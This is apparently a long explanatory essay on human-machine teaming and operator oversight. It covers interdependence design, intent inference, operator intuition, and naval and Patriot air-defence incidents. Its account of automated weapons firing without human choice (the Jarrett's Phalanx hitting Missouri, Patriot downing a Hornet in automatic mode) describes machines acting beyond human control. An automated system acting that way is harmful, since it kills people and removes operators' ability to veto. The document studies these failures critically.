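Each pairing that the designer decides to support leads to three kinds of requirement: what one partner must be able to observe about the other, what it must be able to predict, and how it can direct the other. For the doubtful boat, the watchstander has to see the image, know that the vessel will ask before it gets close, and be able to change what the vessel does by answering. The designer then works out the same requirements for an alternative in which the watchstander performs the task and the vessel helps.

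Each solution can create a new dependency. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to get around obstacles has to tell the dog where to go. A vessel that queries the watchstander about small boats now depends on her being at her desk, so the designer has to return to the design and decide what happens when she is away.

Johnson's team used the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Teams remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk over rough ground, connect a hose and drive a car. The link had a delay of at least half a second. Johnson's team placed first among 26 qualifiers with 52 points, and the runner-up scored 39.

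The hose task shows how the analysis helped. The team first recorded a successful grasp as a script and played it back automatically. The script often failed because the robot couldn't tell whether it had hold of the hose and the operator had no chance to check. Letting the operator watch each step was not enough, because any failure meant starting over. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. The team used 50 scripts during the five hose runs in the contest and did not intervene in half of them. Eight scripts failed, and the operator recovered each time.

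The operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen, but the team also kept a control for moving individual joints. Without the 1% of commands given that way, the team would have failed three of the five runs.

The win is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because the contest compared whole teams, including their walking software and operators, and the method's inventors were using it themselves. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without the method. The failed scripts are stronger evidence, because the table had already listed the robot as unable to check its own grasp.

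### Speech, gesture and a shared record

Schmidt, Wollowski and colleagues (2020) describe a robot meant to build context jointly with a person as they solve problems in a shared space. The robot takes both speech and gestures as input. Their chapter, *Constructing mutual context in human-robot collaborative problem solving with multimodal input*, appears in *Human-Machine Shared Contexts*, the book that grew out of the symposium where they had presented an earlier version.

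The system keeps its information in a "whiteboard-type" architecture. In designs of this kind, separate programs write their findings to a common store and read one another's. Suppose someone points at a block on a table and says "Put that one on top." The speech program can record a request to stack something but can't identify "that one". The gesture program can record which block the person pointed at but not why. A third program can combine the two entries.

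Schmidt and colleagues represent the problem at a fairly high level, which they say makes the shared context accessible. A person can check and correct an entry such as "red block, to go on blue block," but not a list of pixel coordinates. A high-level representation would also suit the watchstander, who can't point at the sea but can click on a contact while saying "Give that one more room."

*A Data-driven Approach Towards Human-robot Collaborative Problem Solving in a Shared Space* describes a plan to learn how people handle such exchanges by recording pairs of people solving a task together, through a web application and an instrumented mobile laboratory. The recordings were meant to train parts of the system. Human pairs are a sensible source, but they can rely on each other's common sense in a way that a person working with a robot can't. The system was still under development, so the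 chapter is best read as a proposal for how to store mutual context.

### Inferring what the operator intends

An operator doesn't explain most of what she does, so some researchers want the machine to work out her intentions from her actions. Pfautz and colleagues built software that recommends documents to intelligence analysts by combining signals such as their search history, their mouse movements and the time they spend on a page. They left its evaluation to future work.

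Maben, Jena and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to search and rescue in *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming*. An operator directs a simulated drone and ground vehicle while software logs camera choices, sensor use and steering commands. The researchers then sort events into perceptions, decisions and actions at six levels, from the physical details of a vehicle's surroundings to the meaning of the whole situation.

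In their worked example of a single mission, the operator spots a survivor on the ground vehicle's video, approaches slowly while checking for other casualties, then speeds up. Debris blocks the way, so the operator backs off. To save time, the operator decides not to use the drone, picks another route, inspects the debris by camera and steers around it, putting stability ahead of speed.

The example shows that the researchers can record a mission and describe it at several levels. It also suggests a moment when the drone might have offered help. The log would record that the operator turned the vehicle, but not directly that the aim was to save time. Maben and colleagues are still working on the statistical model that would estimate intent, and they report no trial of whether help from the drone improves a rescue.

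The planned model is Bayesian, which means that it would start with a probability for each possible intention and revise it after each action. Suppose the watchstander slows her vessel near a fishing boat. With invented numbers, there is a 70% chance that she is worried about the boat and a 30% chance that she is waiting for a free berth. She then zooms a camera in on the boat, which she would do 60% of the time if worried and 10% of the time if waiting. The probability that she is worried becomes

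$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.6}{0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.1} \approx 0.93$$

The vessel could now reasonably show her the boat's predicted path. But the calculation considers only two explanations, so if she has seen a swimmer beside the boat, the result is still 93%, and the vessel may plan a route over the swimmer. It is safer for the vessel to use inferred intent to decide what to show or ask her than to act on it without asking.

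### A software pilot in a human team

Nancy Cooke, Nathan McNeese and their colleagues ran the best-known experiments on a machine as a full member of a team. In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018), McNeese, Demir, Cooke and Myers describe three-member teams that flew a simulated remotely piloted aircraft to photograph targets. One member was the pilot, one planned the route and one took the photographs, so each needed information from the others. The pilot was a computer program in ten teams, an inexperienced person in another ten, and an experimenter who knew the job well in the last ten.

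Teams with the software pilot scored as well on their overall missions as teams with a novice pilot, but they processed individual targets less efficiently. Teams with the experienced pilot generally did best. In a related analysis, Demir, McNeese and Cooke found that teams with the software pilot shared less information than all-human teams, both unprompted and on request. Teams that shared more information unprompted tended to perform better.

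This fits Clark and Brennan's account, because a partner who volunteers a fact at the right moment saves the others from having to realise they need it. But the experienced pilots also flew better, so the comparison with them can't show how much of their advantage came from communication. Mission scores were equal, but with only ten teams of each kind, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

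A more autonomous machine isn't necessarily a better partner. *Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork* (Bradshaw, Dignum and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which students and a software agent moved blocks together. Giving the agent more autonomy sometimes made it harder to follow and led to more breakdowns in coordination.

### Lawless's theory of interdependence

W. F. Lawless, who chaired the symposium, wants a mathematical theory of why some teams do better than others. In *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems* (2022), Lawless argues that social scientists have mostly studied individuals and added up the results, which misses what happens when each member's work depends on the others'.

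The theory borrows the idea of entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. A team has limited energy, and whatever it doesn't spend on holding itself together is available for its mission. In a team whose members fit together well, the whole should therefore produce less entropy than the members would separately:

$$S_{\text{whole}} < \sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i$$

In a team torn by conflict, the inequality is reversed. Lawless also proposes a trade-off between uncertainty about the entropy from a team's structure and uncertainty about the entropy from its performance, with $C$ a constant:

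$$\Delta(\text{structure}) \times \Delta(\text{performance}) \approx C$$

Lawless draws several predictions from this. The best teams have no superfluous members. Nobody can explain a good team's success by examining its members one at a time, or assemble such a team on paper, so organisations have to find the right people by trial and error. Forced cooperation, whether by a monopoly or a government, reduces innovation.

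Some of the evidence is solid but can be explained without the physics. Lawless cites reviews from the US National Academies which conclude that interdependent teams tend to be more productive than the same people working separately, and that a team's performance can't be attributed to its individual members. Lawless also reports that countries in the Middle East and North Africa with better-educated citizens were more innovative, and cites an estimate that two-thirds of company mergers fail. These patterns are compatible with the theory, but also with many others. Lawless attributes the failure of AOL's merger with Time Warner to growth in the structure's entropy, but the only evidence of that growth is the failure itself.

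The quantum parts are analogies. Lawless quotes Schrödinger on entangled particles, whose joint state can be fully known without knowing the state of each. That resembles a team that can't be separated into parts, but it doesn't show that the same mathematics applies. The trade-off looks like Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but Lawless gives no value for $C$ and no measurements of both quantities in the same teams. The reasoning also has a gap, because the equation concerns *uncertainty* about performance, but Lawless uses it to predict a high *level* of performance.

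The prediction about superfluous members is the easiest to test, but it needs the most care. Uber had cut the operators in its test cars from two to one before the fatal crash. If the second operator was superfluous, the theory implies that the cut should have helped. If not, researchers need a way to tell in advance which members are superfluous. Experimenters could add a spare member to some teams and not others, and state beforehand how they will measure fit and what score they expect. Lawless calls the work "physics-in-progress", which seems right.

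### Whether a machine is a teammate

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the idea behind much of this research, that computers are teammates or "co-active partners", and names Johnson and colleagues as people who suggest it. He objects partly because an engineer who imagines a colleague may try to copy what people do and neglect what computers do better, such as precise sensing and displays full of information. A surgical robot, for example, lets a surgeon make finer cuts than a hand could, and the surgeon remains in control. More automation need not mean less human control, although Sheridan and Verplank's scale suggests that it does.

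The complaint is also about responsibility. A vessel can't explain a mistake, lose a licence or go to court as a human colleague can. Talk of a team can also draw attention away from the people who set it up. Lawless concludes that a lack of interdependence between the operator and the car caused the Uber crash. He also faults Uber's safety analysis, but his conclusion about the cause doesn't mention the managers who chose to use one operator and rarely checked on her.

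Wilson and colleagues similarly argue that the phrase "human in the loop" lets organisations sidestep accountability, and they warn that "collaboration" may encourage people to treat machines as human. They also cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies, which found that humans and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them hurt performance when the AI was better than the humans, and helped when it wasn't. Results were also worse for making decisions than for creating things.

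Bradshaw and colleagues had argued the opposite eight years before Shneiderman's paper. They asked what could be more troublesome in fast-moving work than a colleague who does every task well alone but can't coordinate with anyone. They compared automated help to a five-year-old's help with the dishes, which replaces washing with watching the child. On this view, a machine that acts on its own creates coordination work even if people call it a tool, and designers who think of it that way may forget to support that work.

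Shneiderman seems right about responsibility, but his objection doesn't count against most of what the "teammate" researchers ask engineers to build, because he too wants operators to understand and steer their machines. He disagrees with them about how much initiative a machine should have. Lawless and colleagues would let a machine take over from a person who endangers lives, such as the Germanwings co-pilot who deliberately crashed an airliner in 2015. Shneiderman accepts full computer control where a person has no time to act, as with airbags, but in those cases people decide in advance to give control to a device they have tested thoroughly.

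The designers of the watchstander's vessel could leave the word "teammate" out of their specification and write instead that the vessel must report a buoy that has moved, that the watchstander decides how far the vessel stays from a race, and that a named manager is responsible for how many vessels the watchstander has to watch.

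## What operators' intuition can and cannot do

An operator can only tell a machine what she can put into words, and sometimes she has just a feeling that something is wrong. The weight that feeling deserves depends on how she came to have it.

### How experts decide without comparing options

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied the commanders of fire crews, who made more than 80% of their decisions in under a minute. The commanders reported that they usually considered only one option, although the researchers had expected them to compare two at a time. *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance* (Klein, 1997) explains the commanders' approach with the recognition-primed decision model.

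The process starts when an experienced person recognises a situation as a familiar type. This recognition gives her a typical response, a sense of which goals are reasonable, the cues worth watching, and an expectation of what will happen next. In the simplest case, she carries out the typical response straight away. If she has doubts, she first imagines carrying it out in this situation. She acts if it seems to work, adjusts it if she sees a flaw, and moves on to the next most typical response if she can't fix the flaw. She stops at the first workable option, which may not be the best one.

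Suppose the watchstander sees a boat moving slowly in a tight curve near her vessel's route. She recognises a crew hauling in a net and expects the boat to stay where it is for a while. The typical response is to pass well behind it, but when she pictures her vessel making the turn, she notices that it would cross a shoal, so she slows down instead. If the boat then speeds away, contrary to her expectation, she has to work out again what it is doing.

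If the model is right, an expert's first idea will usually be good. Klein and colleagues tested this by having 16 skilled chess players think aloud about four positions each. Grandmasters had judged only 20 of the 124 legal moves worth playing (16%), but 41 of the players' 64 first ideas were among those 20 (64%). In another chess study, when players had about six seconds per move instead of 2.6 minutes, the rate of blunders rose from 11% to 25% among the weaker players and hardly changed among the experts. Time pressure seems to do the most harm to people who know fewer patterns.

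### Decisions in Navy combat information centres

A warship's combat information centre is the room where the crew interprets sensor data and directs the weapons. Kaempf, Miller and Wolf interviewed 31 experienced people from Aegis ships about 14 real incidents and identified 183 decisions (*Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, 1993). Kaempf, Klein and two colleagues published a fuller analysis in 1996. The table gives their counts as Klein reports them.

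| Type of decision | How the officers made it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening (103 decisions) | Matched features to a known type of situation | 87% |
| | Built a story that explained the evidence | 12% |
| What to do (78 decisions) | Acted without deliberate evaluation | 78% |
| | Imagined carrying out the action | 18% |
| | Compared options | 4% |

The officers therefore compared options in only about three of the 78 decisions about what to do. They also seldom built stories to explain what they saw, but in several incidents the story was the key part of the decision. In one, an unidentified aircraft was flying an erratic course, which would make sense if it were a lost helicopter looking for its ship.

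These figures come from people's memories of their own thinking, and an officer who briefly weighed a second option might have forgotten it by the interview. The counts also show only how officers decided, not how well. Collins raises the same doubt about Klein's best-known book in *Gary Klein's Sources of Power*. The chess study is more convincing about how well people decide because chess has an independent standard for a good move.

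### Two conditions for trusting intuition

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein agreed on these conditions even though they had expected to disagree, since Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong.

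Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. People who pick individual stocks fail the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any useful public information. An environment can involve chance and still meet that condition. A good poker player loses many hands but still learns which bets are favourable.

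Operators can feel confident in their intuition even when the conditions for trusting it aren't met. Kahneman and Klein say that confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, so weak but consistent evidence can make a person very sure. Feedback can also mislead. They retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had intuitions about which patients would get typhoid and checked by feeling their tongues. Because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

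### Intuition about a machine that rarely fails

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the watchstander's vessel makes one serious mistake every 500 hours. She supervises it for 1,500 hours a year, and its maker updates the software every two months, so she spends 250 hours with each version and sees half a mistake on average. If the mistakes occur at random, there is about a 61% chance ($e^{-0.5}$) that she never sees a given version fail. An update may also remove the mistake she has learned to spot and introduce a new one.

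When the operator intervenes, she gets worse feedback on her intuition. If she slows the vessel because something feels wrong and nothing happens, she can't tell whether she prevented a collision or wasted ten minutes. She could easily count every uneventful night as a success and grow more confident in her intuition even though it hasn't become more accurate.

The operator gets plenty of practice watching the vessel behave normally. After a few hundred hours, she may be good at noticing that it is turning later than usual, even if she has no idea what will happen as a result. A software update can take away this skill by changing what is normal. But it doesn't change how trawlers or tides behave, so her intuitions about the sea should last.

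Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness "fractionated expertise" and think it is typical of professionals. The danger is that a retired ship's captain may feel as sure about what the vessel's image-recognition software will do as about what a trawler will do.

An employer can improve the second kind of judgement by giving operators practice that the job doesn't provide. Operators could watch each new version handle recorded failures and near misses before it goes into service. After an intervention, a simulation could show what the vessel would probably have done if left alone. Operators could also try Klein's "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and each member spends two minutes writing down why.

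For some questions, a calculation is more accurate than intuition. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with mechanical predictions. The mechanical predictions were more accurate in 63 studies, about as accurate in 65 and less accurate in eight. A formula does well when the cues are weak because it applies them the same way every time. The watchstander shouldn't trust her hunch about which pump will fail next month over a good maintenance model's prediction.

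### HMS Gloucester and USS Vincennes

On 25 February 1991, the British destroyer HMS Gloucester was escorting the battleship USS Missouri in the Persian Gulf when Iraqi forces fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile. On the radar, it looked just like the American aircraft returning to their carrier. Michael Riley, the officer watching the screen, judged it to be a missile. Gloucester fired two Sea Dart missiles less than 50 seconds after its radar detected the Silkworm, according to an Associated Press report of a Royal Navy briefing reprinted by the blog Last Stand on Zombie Island. One of them destroyed the Silkworm. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* adds that flares and chaff had already confused the missile's guidance and it had crossed close behind the battleship.

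Riley said he knew it was a missile because it was moving faster than an aircraft. Experts who studied the radar recordings found that he couldn't have worked out its speed in the time he had. Connors reports a later explanation in *Psychologist Gary Klein has helped the US President make critical decisions*. The Silkworm flew lower than the aircraft, so radar echoes from the land hid it for longer and it first appeared farther out to sea. To someone used to seeing aircraft appear nearer the coast, it seemed to have covered the distance faster.

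Klein treats this as a case of noticing a contradiction. He says people usually explain anomalies away, and are usually right to, but Riley took this one seriously. Riley had watched many returning aircraft but had probably never seen a Silkworm on his screen. To notice the anomaly, he needed practice only with the normal pattern, which the watchstander also gets.

The story is famous only because Riley was right, so one should be careful about drawing lessons from it. Nobody knows how many other officers had the same feeling about a contact that turned out to be friendly. If Riley had been wrong, Gloucester might have shot down an American pilot.

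The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made a mistake of that kind on 3 July 1988. While fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf, they mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that crew members had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. Fogarty's report called this "scenario fulfillment".

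The Vincennes crew had more time than Riley did, since the airliner was in the air for about seven minutes. But they expected an attack, and they misreported the fact that should have made them doubt it. Riley had expected an aircraft and noticed that one contact didn't fit. In Klein's model, decision makers reassess the situation when something violates their expectations. That can't work if the people reading the data report what they expect to find. The crew had probably also had very little practice at picking out an airliner during a gun battle.

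Telling crews to be slower to see a threat would not have been safe. In May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage jet hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles and killed 37 sailors. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* records that the jet's radar locked on to the ship for several seconds. A minute or so later, an operator asked permission to send a standard warning, and the lieutenant in charge answered "No, wait." Two minutes after that, the jet turned towards the ship, but the crew in the combat information centre missed it. The first missile was in the air two minutes later.

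### What the Navy tried after the Vincennes

The Vincennes inquiry concluded that scientists and system designers knew too little about how people make such decisions under stress. The Office of Naval Research responded with a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Its researchers put six-person teams at linked consoles in a simulated combat information centre, had them respond to complex and ambiguous events, and recorded what each person did.

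In *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, a paper from the programme, Hutchins (1996) notes that experienced people rarely use laborious strategies when time is short. The TADMUS team therefore built a decision support system around feature matching and story building, the strategies that Kaempf and colleagues had found officers already using. Its six display modules were meant to help commanders judge whether a situation was developing as they thought, without adding much mental work.

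A display designed for feature matching might plot an aircraft's height over the last few minutes, so that everyone can see it climbing without relying on a shouted report. For story building, a display might list the evidence for an attack beside the evidence against it. Operators need the evidence against an attack because a display that only speeds up matching will speed up wrong matches too.

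Another approach would be to give commanders probabilities. Freeman (1998), in *Critical Thinking in Tactical Decision Making*, objects that people can't picture or plan for an average of two situations. An aircraft with a 30% chance of being harmless is either an attacker or something like a lost airliner, and a commander can plan for each of these but not for something in between.

Training officers to be more thorough can backfire too. Klein cites a 1994 study by Driskell, Salas and Hall in which experienced Navy officers learned to scan all the relevant evidence systematically and review it before deciding. They performed worse than when they could look at only what they needed, in any order. This supports the decision to build on officers' existing habits, at least when they are experienced and in a hurry.

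The Office of Naval Research later funded work on implicit learning, which means picking up regularities without being able to state them, as children do with grammar. The aim was to train sailors and Marines to recognise meaningful patterns sooner, so that they could have useful hunches without years of experience.

Researchers studying the neonatal nurses used explicit teaching instead. They questioned the nurses about particular cases until they had identified the cues, including some missing from the medical literature, then taught those cues to new nurses. Implicit training doesn't require anyone to identify the cues first, but its examples have to be realistic. If a simulator always makes hostile aircraft appear at the edge of the screen, trainees may learn to watch the edge of the screen.

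### When experienced operators step in

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, tested how experience affects the timing and quality of interventions. Their 27 participants were 11 novices, 11 people with some knowledge of AI and robotics, and five with substantial experience in those fields or with the simulator. Each watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems. In each system, the robot would get stuck or make a poor choice at a planned point, and the participant could intervene once by giving it a new location to drive to.

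The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same events until they intervened. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much ground the robot would have covered after each intervention.

Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced participants, who waited until closer to the planned failure. The more experienced participants knew that the robot sometimes freed itself. After intermediate and experienced participants intervened, the robot covered more ground than it did alone, while novices' interventions made no significant difference. Experienced participants were better at pointing the robot away from trouble, whereas in one scenario the others sent it into a narrow tunnel.

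In the third scenario, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had little trouble until late in the run, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this.

Confidence was a poor guide to skill, as Kahneman and Klein would expect. On a ten-point scale, novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 on average, experienced participants at 6.8 and the intermediate group at 4.2. Eight of the 27 participants did not answer. An employer who gave the most confident operators the most freedom to intervene would have given novices more freedom than the intermediate group, whose interventions worked better.

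Five experienced people are too few to say much about experts in general. The published statistics also appear to treat all 108 runs as independent, although each person contributed four, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Waiting did little harm in this task because a stuck robot only loses time, but a watchstander who waits to see whether her vessel recovers on its own may lose the vessel.

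Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help. That would work for failures the robot can detect, such as being stuck against a wall, but not for the third scenario, where the robot did not detect that it was making a poor choice. An operator's sense that something is wrong is most valuable in such cases.

### Acting on an unexplained suspicion

An interface that required the watchstander to give a reason before intervening would have stopped the nurses, who had none at first, and would have recorded a wrong one from Riley. But if a feeling is enough to justify any action, she may interrupt the vessel constantly or do something she can't undo. The sensible compromise is to let her immediately take reversible steps that cause little disruption, without explaining herself.

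How far she should go depends on how informative her suspicions are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that real trouble is developing in one of every 1,000 ten-minute periods. She feels uneasy in 60% of those periods and in 3% of the ordinary ones. The probability of trouble when she feels uneasy is then

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.6}{0.001 \times 0.6 + 0.999 \times 0.03} \approx 0.02$$

The operator's suspicion is wrong 98% of the time, but trouble is still about twenty times as likely as usual when she is suspicious. If slowing down would avert 1,000 units of harm when the trouble is real, it averts about 20 on average, well above the 5 units of harm caused by the delay. An emergency stop might avert 1,500 units when the trouble is real, or about 30 on average, but it would not be worthwhile if it caused 50 units of harm. If she felt uneasy equally often with and without trouble, in 3% of periods,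 her suspicion would carry no information, and even slowing down would cause more harm than it averted.

The interface could therefore have one button that slows the vessel and another that asks it to check again. The check should use a different source where possible, such as a camera if she doubts a radar contact, because the same radar would probably repeat its mistake and reassure her. (In a narrow channel, where slowing down could cost the vessel its steering, the check may be the only safe option.)

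The same reasoning limits what a suspicion can justify. Riley's judgement led directly to firing missiles because a Silkworm left no time for a less drastic response. An operator who has time should use her suspicion to get more information before doing something irreversible. The Vincennes crew had time to recheck the airliner's altitude.

Operators might overuse a button that is easy to press, as the novices' early interventions suggest. The employer can check whether they do by recording each use, what happened afterwards, and what a simulation predicts would have happened if the operator had not pressed it. But if managers hold each false alarm against the operator, she will learn to keep her suspicions to herself. Even good suspicions will mostly turn out to be wrong, so managers should judge her by her record over many months.

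Once things are calm, the interface can ask her what she noticed and what she had expected to see. The second question is often easier to answer. Engineers should keep the sensor recordings as well as her answers, because an engineer with only Riley's explanation would have programmed the radar to look for speed. If the vessel learns from corrections, it shouldn't treat a precautionary slowdown as proof that its plan was wrong.

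## Weapons that a human can veto

People aboard HMS Gloucester decided to fire its missiles. During the same Iraqi attack, a gun on the frigate USS Jarrett, set to automatic mode, opened fire without anyone choosing its target. It locked on to the cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse the incoming missile. According to the US Defense Department's later account, four of the gun's rounds hit the Missouri.

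### Approval and veto modes

The Jarrett's gun was a Phalanx, the last line of defence on many warships. It combines a radar with a rapid-fire gun and can find, track and shoot at a missile by itself. Aegis links a ship's main radar to longer-range missiles, and Patriot does a similar job on land. All three can operate with a human in the loop or on the loop.

| System | When it waits for approval | When it fires unless stopped |
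|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | In manual mode, the operator gives the order to fire | In automatic mode, it engages whatever meets its criteria |
| Aegis | In semi-automatic modes, the computer prepares the shot and a person orders it | In "Auto-Special", it engages whatever matches rules the crew has activated |
| Patriot | In semi-automatic mode, the crew approves each engagement | In automatic mode, the crew can only stop an engagement |

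Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes the Aegis modes in *Army of None* (2018). The crew writes rules called doctrine statements, which can specify a target's speed, height, direction and distance. A rule can also depend on IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a coded radio signal that triggers an automatic reply from friendly aircraft. In Auto-Special mode, Aegis can fire at a target that fits the active rules without anyone's approval, but a person can block the shot with a fire inhibit switch.

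A captain who activates such a rule decides to shoot before there is a target. Suppose the rule covers anything that approaches from the north below 100 metres, flies faster than 250 metres per second and doesn't respond to an IFF signal. It will catch most anti-ship missiles from that direction, but also a friendly jet that is flying low and fast with a broken transponder, in which case a human has to veto the shot to save the pilot.

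The captain can reduce this risk by limiting how long the rule is active. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 friendly aircraft a day pass through the area and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of matching the rule by mistake. If the rule is active for 30 days, 1,200 aircraft pass and the chance of at least one mistake is about 11%. If the captain activates it only during nine ten-minute attacks, about 2.5 aircraft pass and the chance falls to 0.025%. This works only if the ship gets some warning of an attack, and the confusion during the attack may make friendly aircraft harder to identify.

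### The time budget for an incoming missile

A missile that flies just above the waves stays hidden behind the horizon until it is close. A common approximation for the distance in kilometres at which a radar can first see it is

$$d \approx 4.12\,(\sqrt{h_{\text{radar}}} + \sqrt{h_{\text{missile}}})$$

with both heights in metres. A radar 20 metres above the water can see a missile flying at 4 metres from about 27 kilometres away.

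The other numbers in this example are invented. The ship needs 10 seconds to confirm the track and alert the crew, who then need 20 seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and press the button. The ship's missile flies at 750 metres per second and must hit the attacker at least 3 kilometres away, so the ship has to launch it at least 4 seconds before the attacker gets that close.

| | Attacker at 300 m/s | Attacker at 900 m/s |
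|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to 3 km away | 80 seconds | 26.7 seconds |
| Latest useful launch | 76 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Launch if the crew must approve | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Time to spare | 46 seconds | None; 7.3 seconds too late |

The crew has time to approve a shot at the slower missile and still take another. The first interception attempt happens about 47 seconds after detection, which leaves 29 seconds to see whether it worked and fire again. If the crew has to approve a shot at the faster missile, the ship fires too late.

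Even with a veto, the crew has too little time against the faster missile. If the ship fires as soon as it has confirmed the missile, the crew gets the alert and the launch at the same moment. If it waits until the last useful moment, they have 12.7 seconds, less than the 20 they need, and they lose any chance of a second shot. An operator who is nominally on the loop may therefore have a working stop button but too little time to use it.

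Phalanx has even less time. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last 1.5 kilometres in 5 seconds, and one flying at 900 covers that distance in less than 2. People can use judgement with such weapons only beforehand, when they set the criteria and decide whether to switch to automatic mode.

Many weapons don't face this constraint. A drone searching for a parked truck could circle for ten minutes while someone examines the picture, so the argument from missile defence doesn't justify removing human approval for its strikes.

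### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A US Patriot battery's software classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's own. The battery's crew fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio link to another battery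 and had a poor picture of the air traffic around them.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was coming at them, and if they had been right, waiting would have been the wrong choice.

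Soon afterwards, an American F-16's instruments warned its pilot of a radar lock. The pilot fired at the source and hit a Patriot radar. Nobody was hurt, but by then Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft were a danger to each other.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In Scharre's account, the system had reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Crews had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution after the Tornado's loss, but an officer at the battalion's command post now ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare for a possible shot. The battery was still in automatic mode, so the order removed the last barrier to firing. The system launched its interceptors, which hit the Hornet because there was no ballistic missile to hit.

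This was a form of mode confusion. The order would have been a harmless precaution in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it amounted to permission to fire.

A human chose to fire at the Tornado, whereas nobody meant to fire when the Hornet was hit. Requiring human approval might have saved White, but it didn't save Main and Williams, because the people who approved the shot relied on the software's classification and had no other information.

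### What the investigators blamed

In a summary of its review published in 2005, the Defense Science Board judged Patriot a success against ballistic missiles, since the batteries had engaged nine and probably destroyed them all. But coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the same period, roughly 4,500 for every missile engaged. With some 60 batteries deployed, the batteries had potentially millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft.

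Even a very reliable system will make mistakes with that many opportunities. If every battery had observed every sortie once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would have caused two or three wrongful engagements. No battery could see every sortie, so this is only a rough estimate, but it shows why an impressive result on a test range is a poor measure of the risk to friendly aircraft in a crowded sky.

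The board found three main weaknesses. IFF had performed badly, the various air defence units hadn't shared a good common picture, and Patriot's operating rules were largely automatic. Those rules suited a heavy missile attack, which would overwhelm a crew, but Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were in the air. The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

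John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the same events for the Army and published an account, *Patriot Wars*, in 2017. He criticised what he called undisciplined automation, in which developers automated tasks without working out what the remaining human job would require. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army hadn't dealt with this adequately or taught crews when to be suspicious. Its training relied on rote drills, which prepare crews poorly for recognising the rare case that doesn't fit. Crews therefore trusted the system too much, as people did in the complacency experiments with a reliable gauge monitor.

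Hawley's analysis implies that the board's remedy of giving the crew more control helps only if they know enough to disagree with the machine and have some independent information to check it against. Otherwise, requiring human approval would add delay but little protection.

In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 that was returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship missile, and the captain had approved the shot. The Navy's investigation criticised that decision and found that the ship had trained too little with the rest of its group. As with USS Vincennes, the people who made the final decision misunderstood the situation.

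### What US policy asks of operators and designers

The main US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate or require a human to approve each shot.

It is more specific about the operator's interface, which must be "readily understandable to trained operators" and show clearly which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. The interface must also give feedback on the system's status and "clear procedures" for activating and deactivating functions. A Patriot display that met these requirements would have made it obvious that "ready" meant "fire" in automatic mode. However, even a clear deactivation procedure can take longer than the missile's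 flight.

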